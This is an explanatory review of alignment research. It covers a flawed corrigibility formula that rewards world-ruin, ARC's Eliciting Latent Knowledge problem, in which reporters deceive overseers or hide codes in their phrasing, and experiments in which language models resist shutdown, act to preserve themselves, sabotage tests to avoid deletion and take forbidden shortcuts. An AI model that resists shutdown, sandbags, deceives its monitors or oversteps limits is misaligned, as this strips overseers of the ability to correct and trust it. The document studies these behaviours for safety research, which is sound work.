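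Harms warned readers not to rely on these results. He wrote that the formula almost certainly missed what he meant by corrigibility, and that it would be a grave mistake to make such a formula central to training a powerful AI. He trusted carefully chosen examples more. The subtracted term also worried him, because the AI could raise its score by making a world built for one set of values terrible by the standards of others. He thought this needed more work. Even so, in June 2025 Potham and Harms cited his earlier work when they included a formal measure of corrigibility among the rewards that developers might use to train models.

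### Why ruin scores higher

Harms found the flaw in November 2025, while working through another toy problem at a reader's request. An AI that knows what Alice values can check whether her order matches those values, obey if it doesn't, and ruin everything without lowering its score if it does. Harms had reasoned that the first term would make the AI obey. He also thought that the AI would see only h in the second term, so it couldn't work against v in particular, and that disobeying might lower the first term too.

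Suppose two sets of values are equally likely, one favouring pizza and the other cake. An outcome scores 1 under the values it serves and 0 under the other set, and ruin scores −1 under both. The table shows the first term minus the second in each case.

| Values held (h) | Values used to act and score (v) | Obedient AI | AI that ruins the world when actions match values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Pizza | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
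| Pizza | Cake | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Cake | Pizza | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Cake | Cake | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 1 |

When h and v are the same, the two terms cancel out no matter what the AI does. When they differ, the first term contains a mistaken order, and the AI gains a full point by following it. The second term contains an order that matches Alice's values, so the AI ruins the world, and subtracting the resulting −1 adds a point. No policy can score more than 1 in this example.

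People usually ask for what they want, so a real AI would almost always find that people's actions matched their values. It would be obedient only in hypothetical cases where someone had acted on the wrong values. Adding more sets of values doesn't help, because with n equally likely sets, the obedient AI scores 1 − 1/n and the ruinous one scores twice as much. Harms concluded that the AI would make itself incorrigible, take over the Earth and turn as much of the universe as it could into things that people with typical values would hate.

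The ruinous policy works only if the AI knows people's values as well as their actions. If it sees only Alice's order, it can't tell a mistaken order from a sincere one, and ruining the world after every order scores 0. When Harms analysed the shutdown model in 2024, he assumed that the AI knew everything about the person, but argued that this knowledge made no difference. His derivation seems to have gone wrong here. His protection against brainwashing doesn't help, because the AI can follow the ruinous policy without changing anyone's values.

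Harms already had the cases he needed to catch the mistake. In one of his stories, Prince asks Cora for pictures of cats. If he wants them, his action matches his values and the formula favours ruin. The same is true of nearly every story in which Cora does as she is told. Nobody would dispute the intuitive verdict on these stories, so adding more would not have helped unless someone had correctly calculated what the formula implied in one of them. Harms said none of the researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed the problem, but few had examined the mathematics. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at MIRI had seriously checked it.

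### Three possible patches

The obvious patch is to drop the subtracted term. Obedience then scores 1 in the example and the ruinous policy scores 0. But this changes what the AI does when it can't tell what someone wants. Suppose Alice mumbles, and the AI could serve a compromise dish worth 0.9 to either set of values. Every response to an uninformative order scores 0 under the original formula, but the compromise scores 0.9 under the patched one. Harms worried that the compromise might be to gather power, since power is useful for most values. The AI would still have a reason to help people express themselves more clearly, but it might gather a lot of power first.

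His second patch keeps the subtraction but uses a third, independently chosen set of values for the person in the second term. Orders then match values equally often in both terms, so the AI gains nothing by comparing orders with values. Harms objected that this made the formula more complicated, kept the minus sign and still didn't seem to capture what "power" means. The minus sign is a problem because the AI can raise its score by making an outcome worse according to other values. With two possible sets of values, simply serving Alice's pizza scores 0.5, but serving it in a way that is worth −1 to anyone who prefers cake scores 1.

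A review posted under *0. CAST* suggested another version of the formula, which appears to halve the subtracted term. The reviewer thought this would stop the AI from ruining the universe, but not from gathering resources and giving them to the user. Here are the scores for each version, including an example with ten equally likely sets of values.

| Version | Obedient, 2 sets | Ruinous, 2 sets | Obedient, 10 sets | Ruinous, 10 sets |
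|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Second term dropped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Third set of values | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Second term halved | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.3 |

Halving the subtracted term lets the formula pass the case with two sets of values, but it still fails with four or more. For any positive weight w on that term, ruin scores highest once there are more than 2/w − 1 sets.

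Harms withdrew the formula and kept it only as a cautionary tale. His main lesson was that people shouldn't trust his mathematics. He also recommended extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything meant to represent human values.

### Whether the aim survives

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best goal to give a powerful AI if people insist on building one, although he would prefer them to wait. MIRI's staff page *Max Harms* describes the proposal as his main research focus. The formula's failure weakens his claim that corrigibility is simple enough to turn into a formula easily, since his best attempt favoured almost the opposite of corrigibility. It doesn't refute his reasons for wanting a single goal, because they don't depend on the formula.

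Another reviewer of *0. CAST* paid little attention to the formula and didn't see why a formula would matter for AI systems built by current methods. They valued the proposal mainly for its clear account of corrigibility as a single goal, and were more worried that obedient AI would concentrate power among a few people.

Another reader thought developers need a precise description even if they train an AI on examples, because otherwise they don't know what they are aiming for. The reader quoted a comparison with arithmetic, in which someone who knew only that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 would find it hard to choose training examples for addition in general, or to test whether a system had learned it. Manipulation presents the same difficulty. One critic of the formula pointed out that a set of examples might mix several ideas of what manipulation is, and the AI would learn one of them by luck.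 Harms would start with uncontroversial examples from a narrow range of tasks and train the AI to be passive everywhere else.

The self-critique also made Harms less confident about the basin. An AI may behave almost as a corrigible one would and still be built very differently. For example, if neural networks could come close to corrigibility but never reach it, the last improvement would require a new kind of system, and such a large change could easily make things worse. A reader replied that small adjustments might be enough if developers stopped at a moderate level of ability.

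Harms also worried that developers would soon run out of signs that anything was wrong. An engineer who hears an engine grinding can replace parts until the noise stops, but the fault may still be there. Normally the engineer finds out by using the engine, and learns from its failures which signs to look for. With a very powerful AI, the first failure in use could be irreversible. An engineer with a good theory of engines would know to check the exhaust as well as the noise, but Harms thinks nobody has a comparable theory of minds. He therefore expects developers to remove the visible faults long before the AI is corrigible enough to stay that way in unfamiliar situations, after which they would be making it look safer without knowing whether it was.

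The reviewer who saw little need for a formula regarded this as a criticism of how developers train and test AI today rather than of the goal, and was more hopeful that current training would generalise. The reader who suggested stopping at moderate ability also didn't expect corrigibility to last as AI became much more capable, but still wanted developers to aim for it. A moderately capable, corrigible AI could do useful work in biotechnology, and would be more likely than one that flattered its developers to tell them that their safety methods were bad.

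## Eliciting latent knowledge: designing against the worst counterexample

Harms found the flaw in his formula while working on a different problem, but Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, describes looking for flaws deliberately. He thinks of a plausible algorithm for aligning an AI, then of a plausible story about how it fails, then of a better algorithm. An algorithm fails if it could produce an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, or if it costs too much to compete with ordinary training. He rejects an algorithm if he can find one coherent story in which it fails, even an unlikely one.

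If he can't think of a story that defeats a class of algorithms, he fills in the details of one algorithm until he finds a flaw or has something precise enough to build and test. If every algorithm fails, he looks for contradictions in the stories. If he finds none, he tries to combine them into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a success.

Christiano agrees that designing for the worst case may be impossible, and it sounds harder than designing something that usually works. But thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. He can also use simple, extreme examples, since the algorithm has to handle those too, and he doesn't need to predict what future AI systems will look like.

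### A failure story that contradicted itself

In Christiano's first example, an AI predicts what its cameras would show under each of many plans. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. In the failure story, the best-rated plan is to hack the cameras and show people a convincing fiction. AI assistants could help people check the plans, but the AI may have learned things about the world that nobody can break down into pieces small enough for the assistants to explain.

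In imitative generalisation, designers try to solve this by searching for a model of the world that people can understand, instead of training a network that they can't. A candidate model does well if it seems plausible to people and lets them predict the videos accurately. People could then use a good model to work out for themselves whether a plan would hack the cameras.

In Christiano's failure story for this method, an AI models the world as atoms and computes the video directly from their positions. To predict the video equally well, people would need the same facts about atoms. Those facts might take 1,000 bits to describe, and explaining which atoms make up a camera might take another 50. The explanation doesn't improve the predictions, and the search favours simpler models, so it leaves the explanation out. People could then predict every pixel without knowing whether anyone had hacked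 the camera.

This story turned out to be inconsistent, because the AI's computer is part of the world it has to simulate, and a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself. Christiano therefore changed the story so that the AI reasons about some things only roughly, but its concepts are still more basic than ours, or just alien. The difficulty remains, because nothing in the search favors including a translation. He concluded that this version could probably happen and went back to improving the algorithm.

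A failure story can evidently be patched too, so one might suspect that some version will always survive. The patch seems fair here because it makes the story more general. The argument depends on a gap between the AI's concepts and ours, and atoms were only one example.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this difficulty into a research problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. They imagine an AI that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. As before, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to the highest-rated one.

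Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, and the video would look perfect. The owners could install more cameras, but they might have to keep adding them to protect the diamond from their own AI.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't predict what a hacked camera would show. This knowledge is latent, meaning it affects the predictions without being visible in them. They want to attach a "reporter" to the predictor to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

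To show how this might fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that both people and the predictor reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows that show which variables depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for the diamond's location. An honest reporter, called the "direct translator", finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and says whether that point is inside the vault. A "human simulator" uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them.

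| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only situations like the first two, so both reporters get a perfect score, and nobody can tell which one the training will produce. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

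### Three attempts at better labels

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail and a bad reporter that the training could produce there. The builder can argue that the situation is impossible or that the training would produce a good reporter. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

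To win, the breaker has to show that the model understood the question and gave a clearly wrong answer, knowing it was wrong. Borderline cases of "tampering" don't count. This makes the verdicts much more reliable than the ones about Filan's breakfasts.

After the first strategy failed, the builder suggested having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, but the direct translator gives the right one.

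The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts. It checks all hundred flaws, finds the one the operator used, and gets a perfect score. But if the AI later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, this reporter will miss it.

The builder then proposes using AI assistants to speed up science, so that the operator can learn about transistors and use the new attack in the training data. But training a network may be a cheaper way to acquire knowledge than doing science. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could cost much less to train than one that can also explain why. The strategy is supposed to cost only a little more than ordinary training, so people could run out of money before they understood everything the predictor uses.

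The builder's third idea is imitative generalisation, which would look for the best model people could adopt within the same budget. The breaker replies that this model may have no variable for a diamond, the problem from Christiano's essay. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better labels would not be enough, because a reporter can always imitate whoever produces them.

### Penalising the human simulator

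The builder's other approach is to penalise some feature of the simulator's internal workings. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator only has to encode how the predictor represents each human concept. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator.

Suppose describing the human model takes 1,000 units and describing the translation takes 200. The penalty then favours the translator. But a larger predictor, with more layers between its variables and ours, might need a translation of 5,000 units, while the human model would stay at 1,000. In that case the penalty would favour the simulator.

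A penalty on computing time is harder to defeat. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion. The breaker answers that this reasoning might be so easy in every training example that the simulator still takes less computing time. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less convincing than the earlier ones and couldn't rule out a clever set of examples that would make the penalty work.

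"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation. If a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. The simulator has to wait for the rest of the predicted video, because the picture might tear and people would notice.

The breaker then imagines a thief who hacks the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is hacked, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will stay or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty rewards the dishonest behaviour it was meant to prevent.

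### 197 proposals

ARC then invited other people to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round received 30 proposals from 25 people, and that eight people shared $70,000. By the time the contest ended in February 2022, it had 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

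The same announcement gave counterexamples to all six main families of winning proposals. In the most popular family, the reporter earns a reward if its answers help another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. True answers should be useful, while a simulator's answers contain little that isn't in the video. But a reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, so designers would have to restrict the wording and check that the answers are consistent. It could still hide the code in answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Designers could ban irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, there will also be relevant facts that nobody can check.

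Another family penalised reporters for using too much of the predictor's state and failed in much the same way as the penalty for waiting. The other four had different problems.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | The simulator's answer suddenly flips when a fake screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
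| Compress the predictor's state until it can answer questions but not reproduce the video | The simulator needs the video | The best compression may itself rely on simulating people |
| Change the predictor's state to alter one answer, and check whether the others still make sense | The translator's answers depend on the predictor's real picture of events | The reporter may detect the change and simulate a person imagining that situation |
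| Train a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors | An honest reporter needs only small updates | The predictor may acquire a completely new way of predicting |

The contest provides unusually direct evidence of how well passing known cases predicts passing new ones. ARC judged that all 32 winning proposals passed every listed case, but most or all of them then failed on a new counterexample. ARC had already considered most of these approaches, so it may have known some of the new counterexamples in advance, but the contestants had not been given them. The new counterexamples were chosen to make the proposals fail, so we can't infer from them how often the proposals would fail in ordinary use. ARC was unsure whether the counterexample to compression was computationally feasible.

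### What counts as plausible

This method protects against the kind of overfitting that affected the cleaning robot. The builder can't win just by passing the old cases, because the breaker looks for a new counterexample after every patch. The breaker also tries to defeat a whole category of strategies at once, so changing one detail of a proposal rarely helps.

This method doesn't protect against a failure that the breaker never thinks of. At best, Christiano expects some convincing arguments and several years in which people look for a failure story and can't find one, rather than a proof of safety. He says experiments could still reveal failures that nobody anticipated.

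The method also depends on judging whether a failure story is plausible. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a story had to be, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Another reader pointed out that with a loose enough standard, the method would reject an algorithm for any failure that was logically and physically possible. Christiano didn't think he needed to draw a firm line, as long as the remaining failure stories became less plausible over time.

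Computer scientists also design algorithms for the worst case. Their worst case might be a network of points and lines on which an algorithm runs slowly, which they can write down completely, unlike a story about the world. Christiano accepts that this gives them a firmer basis for deciding what counts as a hard case, but he thinks the difference is usually one of degree.

In the contest, this judgement could decide whether a proposal won a prize or only an honourable mention. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave an honourable mention if a code hidden in the phrasing could defeat the proposal, because it thought such codes would almost always be available. It gave a prize if defeating the proposal required what ARC considered a substantial extra assumption. ARC admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

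Many of ARC's counterexamples also assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. If that is false of real networks, many of the rejected proposals might work. ARC didn't claim that the assumption was likely to be true, only that a worst-case strategy has to work even if it is. The method therefore seems to replace the risk of accepting a bad proposal with the risk of rejecting a good one. That is reasonable if accepting a bad proposal could be irreversible, but a rejection by ARC is weak evidence that a proposal would fail in practice.

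One of Christiano's judgements has held up well. In 2021 he thought it likely that AI systems would eventually cheat by making results look good, but he didn't know when. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he treats this as a present problem and writes that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack the AI company Hugging Face for reward and one that would try to take over the US government.

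### Two objections

Some people object that the models in these stories are unrealistic, because no neural network will be a tidy Bayes net or a simulation of atoms. Christiano replies that real networks will be messier but will probably do some of the same things, such as making logical deductions and updating probabilities. If an alignment method fails for simple reasoning, he doubts that it will work for complex reasoning, since he knows of no method that relies on complexity to succeed. A method could more easily work for simple reasoning and fail for complex reasoning, so if it passed the simple case, he would test the complex one next.

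His reply works well against a strategy meant to succeed whatever the network learns, but less well against one that relies on what training tends to produce. If networks usually learn to translate because it is easier, a story in which translation is harder assumes away the reason to expect the strategy to work.

The other objection is that the standard is impossible to meet, because any algorithm will surely fail under some conditions. Christiano's essay put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, though he admitted that this came largely from optimistic intuitions. He noted that researchers in theoretical computer science can often either solve a problem or explain why they can't. He wouldn't expect anyone to design a bridge that stays up in the worst case, but he thinks an AI that looks for ingenious ways to kill people is more like a bug that lets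 someone record everything you type when you open a compressed file. Good code would have prevented the bug, and he thinks the AI's failure should be avoidable too.

One reader found this misleading, because strong optimisation for almost any goal leads to such behaviour by default and nobody can yet describe a design that avoids it. Christiano agreed that the behaviour was in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures. His analogy explains why he is hopeful, but it isn't much evidence that a solution exists. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights, and wanted experimental work to continue alongside it.

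### From asking questions to explaining networks

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would be well on the way to either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution existed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then tried a different approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from the same vault but addresses how to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to. ARC hoped to explain why the model normally predicts a diamond on camera, and then to flag any prediction that came about in another way.

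The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided this plan into three steps: defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviour, and checking whether a particular prediction had the usual explanation. ARC thought finding the explanations was the main technical risk.

By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mostly paused its work on checking individual predictions. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now works mainly on algorithms that estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on examples. For one kind of simple network with random weights, ARC's algorithm is more efficient than sampling. It eventually aims to estimate how often a trained model would do something catastrophic,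 even if the model has never done so in a test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the explanations might be as large as the network and mean nothing to a human reader, because an algorithm would use them.

In the contest, ARC rejected proposals for detecting a human simulator because a reporter could be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could tell how it worked. The 2026 plan is to address this same worst case by monitoring the network throughout training and recording each new structure as it forms.

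A former ARC researcher explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why they came to doubt the programme. One problem was how to divide a limited computing budget among all the things that need explaining. ARC later replied that its plan had become much more concrete and no longer seemed to need a solution to this. But Christiano acknowledged in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

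Christiano, now ARC's executive director, thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He regards the programme as a backup, because he thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

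Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that training based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. They give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports that don't mention sunshine. The developers can mark its answers about rain but not its answers about the sun. The theorem extends the breaker's first counterexample to a whole class of strategies. It doesn't cover penalties on a reporter's internal workings, and it doesn't establish how often training on behavioural feedback alone would succeed.

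Experiments suggest that language models often contain knowledge they don't report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple probes found the right answer in a model's internal activity when its output was wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue. The researchers had planted the secrets, so they could check the answers, which nobody could do in the hardest version of the vault.

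*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes up the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. It trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality, tells the model which kind of evaluator it has, and then asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal one. Some contestants had suggested something similar in 2022. ARC objected that the model might learn only how the evaluators in its training data behave, and give bad answers when asked about a better one. The objection seems to apply here too, but it shows only that the method could fail. Experiments would be needed to measure how often it does.

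## Shutdown thought experiments run on real models

In 2015, Soares and colleagues had to work out on paper what an agent would do when someone tried to shut it down. Researchers can now give a language model a task, tell it that it is about to be shut down, and count how often it complies. Someone still has to judge the behaviour, and the result can depend on details that a thought experiment would leave out.

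### A mathematics test with a shutdown notice

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems. Each model had to request the problems one at a time, and partway through it was told that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

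Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the user's message also told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stronger wording reduced the rate further.

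| What the user's message said about shutdown | Grok 4's resistance |
|---|---|
| Allow it | 72% |
| Allow it even if that interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over any other instruction | 2% |

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different figure for the strictest wording, under which Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. The difference may come from where the researchers put the instruction, which the article doesn't mention. Models receive standing instructions from a developer (the system prompt) as well as messages from a user. Palisade found more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, a detail that a thought experiment about a robot and a button would usually leave out.

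### Rewording the instruction

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By their stricter standard, the model failed if it did anything except immediately request the next problem. When instructed to allow shutdown, it passed in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its written reasoning still treated the mathematics as its main task and often included speculation that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle.

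They then told the model that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that it should keep requesting problems. It passed every time. It also passed every time when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and when the shutdown came after it had finished the problems.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda wrote the new wording to fix Gemini's failures after reading about them in the model's reasoning. To check that they had not overfitted, they tried it on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and found no resistance in 500 runs of each. A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, later repeated part of this in Palisade's set-up. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in the original study, and it never resisted with wording based on DeepMind's.

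The patch therefore worked on models that weren't used to design it, but the situation was always nearly the same. Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't claim that it would work elsewhere. A sentence about shutdown also doesn't prevent other unwanted ways of finishing a task, so a developer who relied on such sentences might have to keep adding them, as in Arbital's example of the banned drugs.

Both teams think the models were mostly trying to finish the mathematics rather than to survive. According to Live Science, Palisade's preferred explanation is that training by trial and reward taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions. This fits the theory of Soares and colleagues quite well, since their agents never needed a wish to survive.

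A model might resist shutdown only because it doesn't know which of two instructions its user cares about more. Gemini's results fit this explanation, because clearer wording stopped the resistance. Grok 4's results are harder to explain this way, since it resisted two-thirds of the time after being told to allow shutdown even if that meant not finishing its task.

### Thorstad's four reasons for caution

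Some people use these results to argue that future AI systems will resist shutdown even when they are about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too, but gives four reasons why the mathematics test doesn't support the claim about catastrophe.

One objection is that the models would have caused no harm by carrying on. A model that ignores a shutdown notice to solve another problem might still stop if people were in danger. This objection also applies to most of the later experiments.

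He also points out that this was a single study of a single task, which was a good reason to wait for more evidence. More evidence is now available, but the rates vary so much that it would be hard to extrapolate from any of them.

Thorstad next argues that the problem lay mainly with Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky, and that the other twelve models could be seen as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair if the question is whether models obey a clear instruction. But without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted nearly as often as Grok 4, and operators won't always think of every instruction in advance.

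His last reason is the DeepMind result, which he takes to show that resistance disappears when a model knows how to comply, and also when it knows the reason for the shutdown. The first claim is right for the models tested. The second is doubtful, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the news about replacement to instructions that already produced perfect compliance. The result shows that the news didn't reduce compliance, but it can't show that giving a reason increases it.

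### Turning ordinary work into shutdown tests

A striking result from one set-up also means less if researchers tried many others before finding it. Palisade says it found the effect on about its second attempt, but readers usually can't know how many set-ups researchers tried. *ShutdownMod* avoids much of this problem by using tasks that other people created for other purposes.

The method takes a record of an agent at work, cuts it off at a random point, adds a request to shut down, and asks a model what it would do next. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature that proves the request came from its operator. Seven models each faced six requests at ten points in each of 150 pieces of work, for a planned total of 63,000 tests. The work came from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (real conversations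 between developers and coding agents).

Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The wording of the request mattered here too, but no single request had the highest failure rate on all three.

| Reason given for stopping | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, just "stop now" | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| A human overseer wants an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
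| Another system has failed and needs the resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| The task has been cancelled | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| The budget is nearly used up | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

Some models treated the budget warning as a deadline and hurried to finish. Others prioritized the task, said they had almost finished, or suspected that the request was fake. On SWE-bench, just over half of the failures came with no explanation.

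Some of the verdicts are also debatable. On SWE-chat, in 46% of the "stop now" failures with a usable label, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" command. Without those responses, the failure rate would be about 1.5% instead of 2.7%, and the plain request would no longer be the hardest one for that data set. The failure rates can also be too low, because a model that neither stops nor continues its work doesn't count as failing. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 8.5% of the time but stopped only 71.5% of the time.

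Obeying every request would also be a mistake, since an attacker could hide one in a file. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the signature check and sent the same six requests as plain text. They also planted fake requests in data the agent would read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The right response to these was to keep working.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
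|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Like the vase and the loaf of bread, these cases are more informative as a pair. Gemini looks very obedient, but a forged message also stops it easily. Fable 5 looks stubborn without the signature check, but it had no recorded failures on these tasks when the check was available, so its refusals may have been sensible caution about messages it couldn't verify. Whether a model can check signatures therefore affects the verdict. The lack of a check doesn't explain every failure, because some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still kept working.

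A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, as Gemini did in the mathematics experiment. *ShutdownMod* had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.79 for the SWE-chat tests, 0.81 for transcripts of real use, and about 0.95 or higher for tests built from the two benchmarks. This suggests that tests built from real conversations are less obvious, although the models being tested may notice different clues.

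### The same model at 1% and at 64%

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost always stopped when an operator sent a signed request, has one of the worst results in a newer test. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how 15 models behave when a person leaves a decision about the model to the model itself. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent discovers that its dose checks are faulty and has to file a report that will get it switched off. Agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse such outcomes in 26.4% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 64%.

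The difference again depends partly on how the behavior is judged. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. A good robot in the off-switch game also lets the person decide, but Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision. They acknowledge that it can be reasonable.

Their experiment also separates self-preservation from the motive to finish a task. The mathematics test could not do this, because a model had to stay on to finish the problems. The agent blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when it faced permanent deletion and in 12% when it faced restrictions instead. With restrictions, the share of runs in which it resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. In another comparison, agents deliberately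 failed a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

Other agents resisted shutdown for other people's sake. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but this rose to 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but in this case the agent's behaviour changed along with its stated reasons.

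Results from other experiments differ on how much the threat of deletion matters. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with a shortcut that was usually forbidden. Models took such shortcuts in 5.1% of runs. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but putting the model's existence at stake had no comparable effect. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to judge the same software upgrade, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. Most models based their judgment on their role rather than the upgrade's merits more than 40% of the time. Describing the successor as a continuation of the model reduced this bias, and describing it as a competitor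 increased it.

These experiments use different models, situations and definitions, so it is hard to tell which difference explains why their results disagree. Several of them change one detail at a time within the same situation, which gives better evidence than comparing overall rates between experiments.

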